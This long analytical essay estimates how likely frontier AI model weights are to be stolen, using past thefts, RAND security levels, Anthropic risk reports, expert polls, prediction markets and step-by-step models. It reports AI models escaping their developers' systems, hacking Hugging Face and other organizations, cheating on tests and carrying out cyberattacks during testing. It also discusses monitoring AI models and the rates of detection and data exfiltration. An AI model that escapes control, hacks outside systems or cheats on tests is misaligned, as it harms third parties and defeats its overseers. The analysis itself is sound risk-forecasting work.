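A developer may not notice a theft on its own, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Finding out depends on someone reading the right logs. OpenAI was slow to detect even its own runaway models, which were running on its own machines. According to a Reuters timeline relayed by Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*, a model first tried to break out around 9 July and was inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's staff found clues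 in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The company later conceded that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals.

Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations since April without the company knowing. Attackers at the three hosting companies stole customers' text for months before researchers caught them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

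Two terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a stream of customers' text or a model browsing the internet, and developers presumably watch the machines that hold their weights more closely than most others. But an intelligence service would take more care than a test model that was trying to cheat, and it could move the files slowly.

Companies that notice a theft may disclose it late or not at all. The table lists six incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the public learned of at least five from someone other than the company: prosecutors in Ding's case, newspapers and magazines for the forum and both Mythos incidents, and Hacktron for its own test, 50 days later. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, suspects that OpenAI disclosed the July escape partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. Even business partners may be told late.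 Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October, and Notion says Fireworks told it on 2 November.

Journalists and talkative employees, on the other hand, make a theft more likely to become public. AI developers attract far more press attention than a naval contractor, and a theft that dozens of staff had to investigate might well reach a newspaper. The OpenAI forum story did, although it took more than a year. Rumours don't always come with details. Constantin relays a Financial Times report on espionage against technology companies that mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which would pick up conversations rather than weights.

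The law requires AI developers to disclose only some breaches. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and US rules require listed companies to report a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the government can delay a report on national security grounds, and it would have an obvious reason to do so if a foreign state stole a frontier model. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it causes death or injury.

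### Counting developer-years

The relevant exposure is the time a frontier developer held weights it was trying to keep closed. A simple rule is to count from the date each developer announced its first leading closed language model to 5 December 2026.

| Developer | Clock starts with | Developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, June 2020 | 6.5 |
| Google | LaMDA, May 2021 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | 3.7 |
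| xAI | Grok, November 2023 | 3.1 |
| Total | | about 19 |

Meta gave away its best models for most of this period, so its more recent closed models would add less than one firm-year. The total is somewhat below the illustrative 24 firm-years used earlier.

The total depends on which developers and years we count. Few spies probably cared about GPT-3 in 2020, so we could count only from 2023 onward, which leaves about 15 developer-years. If we instead add six companies whose closed models are a little behind the leaders, at three years each, the total is about 37. But several of the obvious candidates are Chinese, and we would be even less likely to hear of a theft from them, so the larger total is less informative than it looks.

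Counting LLaMA as a theft would require adding Meta's years since February 2023, which gives one case in about 23 developer-years, or 4% a year. This rate mixes two very different risks, since a developer can remove most of the risk of a leak like LLaMA's by not giving out copies.

The most recent developer-years are also weaker evidence than the rest, because a theft during them could easily still be secret. The public did not learn of the OpenAI forum break-in for about 15 months, and around 5 of the 19 developer-years fall within the past 15 months.

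Break-ins that stopped short of the weights are more common. OpenAI's forum, Ding's files and the repository credentials are three losses of internal secrets in 19 developer-years, or about 16% a year. Counting Hacktron's test would raise this to 21%. If one in ten such intruders could have copied the weights, the rate of weight theft would be around 2% a year. The one in ten is a guess, as it was for source code, and we can't check it against these incidents.

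On the six criteria, this class is the best match for the defenders and the asset, and one of the worst for visibility.

| Criterion | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker skill | Fair | The known intruders are mostly individuals, criminals and researchers, and few if any are OC4 |
| Attacker motive | Good | Some wanted the models themselves, but others wanted customers' data or test answers |
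| Defender's security | Very good | The frontier developers are the companies in question, though their defences have changed since 2020 |
| Size and portability | Very good | The exposure covers frontier weights themselves, although the weights that leaked were much smaller |
| Visibility of successes | Poor | Lost weights have surfaced only when someone published them |
| Countable denominator | Very good | There are only a handful of frontier developers |

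Security has probably improved over the period. Constantin reports that OpenAI now walls off parts of its offices, that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its staff, and that most Meta employees cannot enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. Interest from foreign states has also grown, so it isn't clear whether the early years make the present risk look too high or too low.

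The count for this class is zero publicly known thefts of closed frontier weights in about 19 developer-years.

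## How security reports and company risk reports have used past thefts

A security report can use a past theft to illustrate the danger, to prove that a method of attack works, or as one case in a count that yields a rate. The estimates for keys, code and weapon designs all came from counting. RAND and Anthropic, which have both published detailed work on protecting weights, do almost no counting of past thefts. RAND mostly uses past attacks to prove that a method is feasible, and Anthropic mostly lists the kinds of attacker it is preparing for. Their reports are therefore a poor source of rates, but they help a forecaster decide which past thefts are relevant.

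### RAND's precedents

RAND compiled its 38 methods of attack from published sources and interviews with 32 people, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers included a suggested method if they found at least one successful real attack that had used it on any digital system. They also included methods without a public example if most of the experts who discussed them thought they were likely to emerge, or if several said they had already been used in secret.

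Under this rule, a method that somebody used once counts the same as a method that criminals use every day. The victim doesn't have to be an AI company, and what was stolen doesn't have to resemble weights. The rule makes sense for planning a defence, because a developer has to block any method that capable attackers have, however rarely they use it. It also avoids the bias towards famous thefts, since an obscure theft proves that a method is feasible just as well as a famous one does. But RAND didn't try to find out how many organizations faced the same method and lost nothing, so its precedents lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate of theft.

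RAND also uses some past attacks only as illustrations, listing organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The Google and Microsoft examples, the 2009 break-in and the 2022 Lapsus$ theft, are both in the source code record. RAND uses the Lapsus$ theft to show that a rich company with good security can still be breached. In the count of the 20 most valuable technology companies, the same theft is one case in 100 firm-years, which adds one percentage point to the rate.

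RAND cites a few figures on how much hacking states do, which is the closest it comes to giving frequencies. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, for example, and North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such work. These figures suggest that the most capable states make many attempts, but they don't show how many of the operations were attempts to steal from companies, or how many succeeded.

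### What a feasibility score means

RAND scored each method's feasibility for each attacker tier from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the 38 methods score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A developer can more or less ignore those eight unless it worries about foreign intelligence services as well as criminals and ordinary spies.

When RAND's researchers built the five security levels, they mainly checked whether a method's score for a tier was above 1. If it was, they added the countermeasures for that method to that tier's level. A 2 and a 5 both pass this test, so the levels depend much less on the exact scores than a reader might expect.

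The scores come from expert judgement rather than counts. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on drafts and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Because some experts answered in words or ranges, RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than as averages.

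If an expert said that a tier couldn't use some method but there were known cases of that tier using it, RAND disregarded the expert. Known attacks could therefore raise a score, but a lack of them couldn't lower it. RAND argues that most attacks by well-funded states stay secret, so an analysis based only on detected attacks would understate the threat. That is a good reason not to treat a lack of known attacks as evidence of safety. But this approach makes the scores lean towards what attackers could do, so a forecaster who read them as typical outcomes would probably overestimate the risk.

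The experts' estimates are also least reliable for the attacks that matter most. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about the two most capable categories of attacker, OC4 and OC5, and about methods involving spies, suppliers or physical access to buildings.

Even an accurate score would be hard to turn into an annual probability of theft. Each score describes a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in its tier, against an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if getting them would take several more steps. Both choices make the scores higher than the chance of a complete theft from a frontier developer. But an attacker who fails can try again or use a different method.

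RAND attaches no percentages to the scale, and the choice of percentages greatly changes the estimate. Suppose a theft takes three independent steps, each with a score of 4. If a 4 means a 70% chance of success, the attacker has a 34% chance of completing all three steps. If it means 90%, the chance is 73%.

RAND later applied the same approach to research ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 methods of attack and define five security levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They explicitly address what security a developer would need if it wanted to protect a given idea from an attacker of a given strength, and leave it to others to judge whether the protection is worth its cost.

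Their experts rated careless or disloyal staff as a highly feasible route for attackers in every tier, including hobbyists. The rating shows how much feasibility depends on what the attacker is trying to steal. It shouldn't raise estimates for weight theft, because nobody can give away weights in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a developer might reasonably defend its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2, if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. To make that choice, the developer needs a view of how likely adversaries are to target each, which it has to get from somewhere else.

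### Whom Anthropic's protections are meant to stop

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard that the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. Under this standard, the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its threat model covers six routes, from infected laptops to break-ins at suppliers, and cites no past theft for any of them.

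"Most attackers" includes criminal gangs, activists, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. Anthropic places three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

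The last definition depends on access, not skill. Even a brilliant researcher is in scope if they can't load the weights, and anyone who can is out of scope. The standard therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal a model, although some of its controls should hinder them too.

The exclusions cover most of the thefts that produced the rates in earlier sections.

| Record | Thefts counted | Thieves | Would ASL-3 cover such an attacker? |
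|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest cryptocurrency exchanges, 2025–26 | 3 | North Korea | No |
| Source code at 20 large technology companies, 2021–25 | 5 | Lapsus$ (3), a Russian state group (2) | Yes for Lapsus$, probably not for the Russian group |
| Designs at ten large defence contractors, 2007–18 | 2 to 4 | Hackers linked to China | No |

Of these 10 to 12 thefts, only the three by Lapsus$ clearly involved an attacker that ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Most attackers are probably in scope, but most serious thefts are committed by attackers who are not. The list somewhat exaggerates the share of out-of-scope thefts, since any list of very large thefts from very large firms will include many by states. Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop out-of-scope attackers, but they could still fail.

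Anthropic's reason for the exclusions has changed. In May 2025 it wrote that it left out state programmes because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which implies that a theft by a state would do little damage. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says instead that stopping such attackers would take investments beyond what the company had achieved. Here Anthropic concedes that its defence isn't good enough and offers no reassurance about the damage. The newer reason is more informative for a forecaster because it is about whether a theft would succeed.

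All the earlier ranges depended on a guess about how many intruders could steal a complete copy of the weights, and two of the company's controls affect that guess. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to leave. The other requires a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights, so an intruder who takes over one account may still be unable to load them.

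Both controls support the lower guesses, such as one intruder in ten, at least for thieves in a hurry. That support is weaker for an intelligence service that can wait a month and take over a second account. In 2025 Anthropic called its data limits "preliminary" and expected them to make theft very difficult only over time. Outsiders can't check how low the limits are now.

### Risk ratings in words

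Anthropic's February report rates four catastrophic risks. It calls the risk from fully automated research "very low". It calls sabotage by AI models and the production of known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and the production of new types "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report treats weight theft as one way somebody might get help with a weapon, not as a separate risk, and its appendix on weight security gives no probability of theft.

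The risk of catastrophe can be "very low" even when the risk of theft is high. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance per year of stealing a model, and that one in 1,000 such thefts leads to a catastrophic attack. Theft then adds only 0.01 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe. The company could call that very low, so the label doesn't show how well it guards the weights.

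Incidents can change a company's risk ratings. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the company's August report, which raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that AI models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. Anthropic's reasons included recent incidents in which its own models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. The company used past cases as evidence, much as a forecaster would use them to adjust a rate. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the change means the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

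The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states its main claims in words, such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". An appendix on how Anthropic monitors the use of its own models treats weight security partly as a barrier against those models. Faisal reports that the company again excluded skilled insiders, and states that have new methods of attack, from its scope. The company also admitted that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said that no frontier developer's was.

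Anthropic does publish some numbers. The February report says that in one test, an AI system that monitors other AI models for misbehaviour caught 91% of 187 staged attacks. The company also hires outside testers to attack its weight protections. The share of those tests in which the testers got close to the weights would be a much better guide to the chance of success per attempt than anything RAND's experts could offer. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep such results secret, since they would help attackers judge whether an attempt was worthwhile.

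Company policies also use tiers as targets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this industry-wide recommendation on its own, because if one developer held back while others went ahead, the least careful companies might end up leading the field. For the biological threshold, its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which is well below SL4.

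OpenAI's comparable policy is its Preparedness Framework. RAND cites the 2023 version, alongside Anthropic's policy, as an example of matching a model's capabilities to safety requirements. Such policies set out what protection a model should have, which doesn't require estimating how often that protection will fail.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

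According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, because RAND couldn't have measured the limits on outgoing data or watched how carefully employees approve each other's requests from outside, and such details could determine whether a company reaches SL3 or just misses it.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that the company is vulnerable to states. Stopping standard operations by intelligence agencies requires SL4, and Anthropic itself reports that it can't yet defend against state attackers who use new methods. So the disagreement is mostly about how well the company would withstand well-organized criminals and ordinary insiders.

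The rating for OpenAI can be compared with at least one outside test, the Hacktron break-in. The break-in required skills that fit OC2 or OC3, which is about what one would expect at a company just short of SL3, though a company may protect its weights far better than its code.

Reuters' summary also covers a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Those networks are presumably better protected than an AI company's, so if the report is right, a developer at SL3 would probably struggle against the same attackers. Like RAND's precedents, the case is evidence that such a break-in is possible, but it can't be used to estimate a rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

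The hackers reportedly used an AI tool called Artex, which automates attacks so users can target many organizations in quick succession. If such tools spread, the number of attempts per developer could rise quickly, and estimates based on past rates would be too low.

According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the US government should give AI companies access to classified threat assessments. Those assessments might include how often states have tried to break into these companies and how far they got, information missing from the public record.

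### Whether tiers can replace probabilities

A developer can use a security level such as RAND's SL4 without trusting any of the theft rates estimated from past cases. Those estimates range from 0.2% to 10% per developer per year, and they depend heavily on guesses about secrecy and about how many intruders could copy a whole model. A developer that has decided it must keep its model from foreign intelligence services needs something like SL4 whether the rate is 0.2% or 10%. RAND also lists the measures for each level, so the developer can see what to add next. An auditor can check whether a measure is in place, but nobody can check a claimed 3% annual risk by watching one company for a year.

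Secrecy also affects tiers less than base rates. Hidden thefts make a base rate too low by an unknown factor, but one known success is enough for RAND to list a method, and RAND accepted experts' word for some secret successes.

However, a developer needs some idea of how likely intelligence services are to attack before it decides that it must stop them. The stronger levels are expensive. Mehta relays Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, which could slow the development of models. A company weighing six months of delay against a lower risk of theft needs to know roughly how much lower the risk would be, as does a government deciding whether to require the spending or an insurer setting a price.

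Two planners can agree on a developer's security level and still estimate very different probabilities of theft. Suppose both accept that the developer is at SL3 and that an OC4 operation against it would have a 30% chance of success. One expects such an operation once in ten years, which gives about a 3% chance of theft per year. The other expects two a year, which gives 1 − 0.7², or 51%. RAND's levels can't resolve this disagreement because they rate defences, and the planners disagree about how often attackers will try.

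A tier can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that this could change substantially. If AI tools let a criminal gang do what only an intelligence service could do in 2024, a developer that met SL3 that year may no longer stop the attackers SL3 was designed for.

Tiers and base rates work better together than alone, because a rating shows which part of a past rate to adjust. The upper estimate from source code, 4.5% a year, was half the sum of 3% for Lapsus$ and 6% for states. A developer that could stop every gang like Lapsus$ would still face half of the 6%, or 3%. The lower estimate of 0.2% came entirely from Lapsus$ thefts, so it can't be used to estimate that developer's remaining risk. The ranges from exchanges and weapon designs would hardly change, since nearly all of those thieves worked for states.

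## What experts, markets and step-by-step models estimate

A planner can't tell from a developer's security level how often attackers will try to steal its weights. Some people have estimated the chance of theft more directly, by polling experts, trading on a prediction market, or multiplying a chain of smaller estimates. These methods still depend on past cases, though the forecasters often don't say which ones.

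### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast supports AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month. Dean gives no probability for the theft, and because a scenario has to describe definite events, readers can't tell whether Dean thought a theft by that date was 30% or 80% likely.

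The closest thing to a probability estimate is an anonymous poll that Dean cites, from a November 2024 AI security workshop in Berkeley. Of 27 respondents, 21 (78%) agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not the chance of a theft. Someone who put the chance at 55% would have agreed, and so would someone who put it at 95%. If everyone who agreed put the chance above 50%, and everyone else put it at 50% or less, the group's average was between 39% and 89%. For five US developers over five years, that is roughly 2% to 8% per developer per year, assuming independence.

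This fits the upper part of the ranges from past thefts, which run from 0.2% to 10%, but it doesn't strongly confirm them. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most experts do, and they presumably know the famous cases those ranges are based on.

In January 2025, ten people at a second session gave probabilities. They estimated a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights from the US in 2027. Dean raised this slightly, which is why the government finds out in time in the scenario. The public would presumably learn of such a theft less often than the government, or later.

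Dean's forecast put the leading US company at security level 2 in December 2025 and level 3 (3.3 on a finer scale) in December 2026. Reviews that month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, so the forecast was close and perhaps slightly optimistic. The comparison is approximate because Dean's levels include the 95% standard for two-month attempts and RAND's don't.

By that standard, a developer at level 3 has less than a 95% chance of stopping a typical operation by an intelligence service. Level 3 is consistent with a 90% chance or a 10% chance.

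The rest of the forecast looks harder to meet. Dean forecasts that the leading company will reach level 4 by August 2027 and level 5 by December, with a lot of government help. The ten people polled in January gave a 41.5% chance that the huge planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upward too, to fit the scenario's rapid progress. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that some components RAND suggests for level 5 do not exist yet. If developers stay near level 3 longer than Dean expected, they will also be exposed to state attackers for longer.

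### Spies in the Manhattan Project

Dean explicitly uses a reference class to estimate how many employees are leaking secrets. The forecast assumes that in December 2024 about 1,000 people at the leading US company had access to its important research secrets, and that 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking those secrets as spies or under coercion. Dean justifies the 0.5% as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. In the forecast, the share rises to 1%, or 20 people out of 2,000, by December 2026.

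Dean doesn't name the spies or explain who belongs in the top 1,000. Historians know of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Others worked elsewhere in the project, so five is a plausible count. However, Greenglass was a machinist and may not have been one of the 1,000 most important people.

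The choice of denominator affects the rate more than whether Greenglass counts. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, so even 20 spies would be only 0.02%, compared with Dean's 0.5%. Dean's narrower class is the better match, because most of those workers built or ran factories and knew little about the bomb. But Dean's 1,000 is just a round number. If the same five spies were all among the top 500, the rate would be 1%.

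Choosing the Manhattan Project probably pushes the rate up. People remember its security partly because it failed, so this is another class chosen for its famous thefts. A fairer class would include other large secret programmes, including any with no known spies. But the number of known spies is a minimum. Seborer's name didn't become public until 2019, more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos.

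Motives differ as well. Several of the Manhattan Project's spies were communists who volunteered to help a wartime ally of the United States. A government that wants AI secrets today may have to rely more on money or threats, which could make recruitment harder or easier.

The January poll gives a similar figure. Participants put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers on a US government project at 51%, even if the government tried to screen them out. If each researcher is an independent risk, that is about 0.36% per researcher (1 − 0.49^(1/200)). But the participants may have been thinking of the Manhattan Project too.

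Dean's conclusion that a leading developer probably employs at least one spy doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Among 1,000 people, the chance of at least one spy is over 99% at a rate of 0.5% and still 63% at 0.1%. It falls to 18% only when the rate is about 0.02%.

Estimating the chance of weight theft from the number of spies is much harder. The atomic spies passed on documents and things they remembered, so Dean sensibly uses their record for research secrets. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees could also work with the weights in late 2024, but the record doesn't show how likely a spy among them would be to get a full copy out, because nobody on the Manhattan Project had to smuggle out terabytes. The estimate depends heavily on that likelihood. If each of five spies had a 10% chance per year of getting a full copy out, the company would have a 41% chance of losing its weights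 that year. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 5%.

### Prediction markets and surveys

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. The market closest to weight theft is *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...* on Manifold, which uses play money, according to The Information. The market resolves as Yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. On 9 May 2026 the price was 41%.

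That price is hard to reconcile with the record. Four developers over the rest of 2026 amount to about 2.6 developer-years, so a price of 41% implies that each had about an 18% chance per year of announcing a theft. At that rate, there would have been only a 2% chance of no announced theft in the roughly 19 developer-years counted earlier. The risk may have been higher in 2026 than before, but it would have to be much higher to justify the price. If developers announced only some thefts, the implied rate of actual thefts would be higher still.

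Thin trading is a likely explanation. The market had 36 traders, and an automated account with an estimate of 18% moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% with a single bet of 78 units of play money. Another automated account, with an estimate of about 25%, had bet against a theft when the price was around 54%. Neither bet enough to bring the price down to its own estimate. In a deep market with real money, somebody would probably have bet more.

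The second of these accounts also cited the AI 2027 forecast as a reason for its bet, because the theft in that scenario happens in 2027, not 2026. The market and Dean's forecast are therefore not fully independent.

The wording also requires the developer itself to disclose the theft, so a government accusation or a thief publishing the weights wouldn't be enough on its own. It isn't clear whether an employee copying files counts as a cyberattack, and the list of companies leaves out xAI. These conditions make a Yes less likely than a theft, although the theft of any proprietary model counts, even a small or outdated one.

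None of the four companies had announced such a theft by 5 December 2026. If the daily risk implied by the May price had stayed constant, the remaining chance for the year would be about 6%. A No would be only weak evidence that the 41% was too high, since an event with a 41% chance fails to happen 59% of the time.

Other questions have attracted even fewer forecasters. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* stood at 50% in December 2025 with three traders. With so little trading, that is probably little more than a starting price, even though the question's rules are unusually careful. They specify how much computing power the developer must have used to train the model, require a complete copy or one from at least 70% of the way through training, and list who can make the attribution.

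Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, asks in *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...* whether the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also took any OpenAI weights with them. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the break-in used at least three previously unknown security flaws, so the models were capable hackers. But the forecast covers only one incident, and a Yes might not count as weight theft in the sense used here unless an outside party ended up with a usable copy.

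| Question | What has to happen | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley workshop | A state steals frontier weights from a US company before 2030, even in secret | 27 | 78% agreed it was most likely |
| Manifold, four developers | One of them announces before 2027 that a cyberattack took its weights | 36 | 41% in May 2026 |
| Manifold, Russia | An authoritative source publicly blames a Russian actor for a theft before 2030 | 3 | 50% in December 2025 |
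| Metaculus, July break-in | Somebody confirms before 2027 that the models took OpenAI's weights | 14 | 7% in September 2026 |

Averaging these figures would be wrong because they are answers to four different questions. Metaculus has also used broader wordings. *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab...* covers weights "stolen or leaked" before 2030, so another leak like LLaMA's could resolve it as yes. *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI...* is about how much computing power was used to train whatever model is exfiltrated, which at least distinguishes the theft of a frontier model from the theft of a small one.

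Larger expert surveys have mostly asked about other things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of national security professionals, 42 of whom answered a section on cybersecurity. Of these, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term. The summary gives no probability of weight theft, though Cybersecurity Dive reports that the experts expected basic security failures to be a leading cause of such thefts.

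### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also break a theft into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has developed this approach for cyberattacks in general. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. To estimate the probability of a theft, we can leave out the harm.

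The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step. For three steps, s₁, s₂ and s₃, it is P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂), where the bar means "given that". An intruder who gets past a developer's outer defences is probably more skilled than the average attacker, and so more likely to complete the next step. Multiplying the average attacker's success rates for each step would therefore give too low a result.

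The numbers in this weight theft example are only illustrative. Five states each attack a given developer once every two years, which makes 2.5 attempts a year. Half of the attempts get into the network, a fifth of those reach an account that can load the weights, and three in ten of those get a complete copy out. Each attempt then has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3% chance of success, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.97^2.5, or about 7%.

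Modest errors in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. If all five inputs were too high by a factor of 1.5, the right answer would be 1%, and if all five were too low by the same factor, it would be 45%. Independent errors of that size would partly cancel, giving a typical range of about 3% to 17%. But some errors have a common cause. For example, someone who overestimates the skill of intelligence services will probably overestimate the probability of every step.

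Murray, Quarks and colleagues (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack to find out how much AI helps attackers. One is espionage by OC5 attackers, but none is specifically about stealing weights. They first estimated each quantity for attackers without useful AI, mostly from historical frequencies and case studies. Nine security experts then estimated how AI of various abilities would change the numbers for ransomware attacks on small companies.

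The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The researchers also had a language model play security experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. For weight theft, the quantity equivalent to the number of attackers is how often states try to steal weights, and public evidence on that is especially poor.

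SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. The researchers gave a security expert 12 probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for common kinds of attack, although only one expert was tested. A bad number for weight theft would be harder to spot, because reviewers have no reliable estimate to compare it with. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

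### Each step needs its own reference class

A forecaster who breaks weight theft into steps still needs a source for every number. The methodology paper says it relies heavily on base rates for its starting estimates. Doing the same for the example above would mean finding five sets of past cases to replace the invented numbers.

| Input | Where a number could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
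| Number of states that try | States known to have stolen weapon designs or source code | Some have never been caught |
| Attempts per state per year | Attacks on exchanges or military contractors | Victims count attempts differently |
| Chance of getting into the network | The same attacks | Recorded success rates vary enormously |
| Chance of reaching the weights | Break-ins at AI developers | No intruder is known to have reached a frontier developer's closed weights |
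| Chance of getting a full copy out | Large data thefts at other companies | Most of those thieves could make do with part of the data |

Estimates of the chance of getting into the network can be badly wrong, depending on which data they use. Of the 58 North Korean attempts on Binance in 2026, fewer than 2% succeeded. Among the military transport contractors in the Senate inquiry, 9 of the 20 events (45%) that the FBI had warned about were successful intrusions. The difference is probably largely due to what each organization counted. Binance included attempts that it blocked early, whereas the FBI presumably issued warnings mainly about serious ones.

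The number of attempts and the success rate have to come from the same record, or at least from records that define an attempt in the same way. Replacing the example's 50% success rate with Binance's, while keeping the example's 2.5 attempts, would wrongly cut the annual chance of theft from 7% to about 0.3%. Using Binance's 58 attempts as well brings it back to about 6%.

Adding steps to a model doesn't necessarily improve its estimate. Murray and Barrett acknowledge that, although narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, a detailed model will miss some attack routes that an expert would allow for in a single overall judgement. It may also combine answers from people who were imagining different attacks. The cyber models therefore use broad steps for the most capable states, whose methods are often unknown.

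The inputs also affect each other over time. A state that finds a developer easy to break into will probably come back, and a developer that catches an intruder will tighten its defences. A model that assumes a fixed number of attempts per year leaves out both effects. A base rate from past thefts includes the effects of attackers and defenders responding to each other, though in another industry.

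I think the best reason to use a step-by-step model is that it shows people where they disagree, which may be only about how many states are trying to steal weights. The model also makes it easier to use news about a single step. If a developer cuts the number of accounts that can load its weights, a forecaster can lower one input, whereas a forecaster using only the record of thefts from Boeing would not know how much to change the estimate.

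### How long the theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model only the last step, in which an intruder who has already reached the weights needs T days to get a complete copy out. Each day the developer has the same chance, p, of noticing. The theft succeeds if the intruder goes unnoticed for all T days, so the chance of success is (1 − p)^T.

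If p is 0.1% and T is 188 days, the chance of success is 0.999^188, or about 83%. If p is 1%, it falls to 15%.

T depends on the model's size and on how much data can leave each day without attracting attention. Dean expected frontier weights to grow from two terabytes in December 2024 to eight in December 2026. At the hypothetical limit used earlier, one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to leave and eight would take 93. Brown and colleagues argue that T could be much shorter than a model's size suggests, so a developer shouldn't rely on size alone.

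Brown and colleagues assume that p, the daily chance of detection, is 0.1%, and call this value "highly situational". The obvious reference class for estimating it is past intrusions. If intruders go unnoticed for D days on average, p is roughly 1/D. Su Bin's partners were reportedly inside Boeing's network for three years, which suggests a p of about 0.09%. OpenAI's staff found traces of their runaway models about ten days after the first attempt to break out, which suggests about 10%. At 10% a day, a theft lasting 188 days would almost certainly be detected before it finished.

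The two cases give answers that differ by a factor of 100, so they can't settle the question. Neither intruder was trying to move terabytes of weights, which might be easier to notice than anything they did. Such records also omit intruders whom nobody ever noticed, so estimates of p based on these records will tend to be too high.

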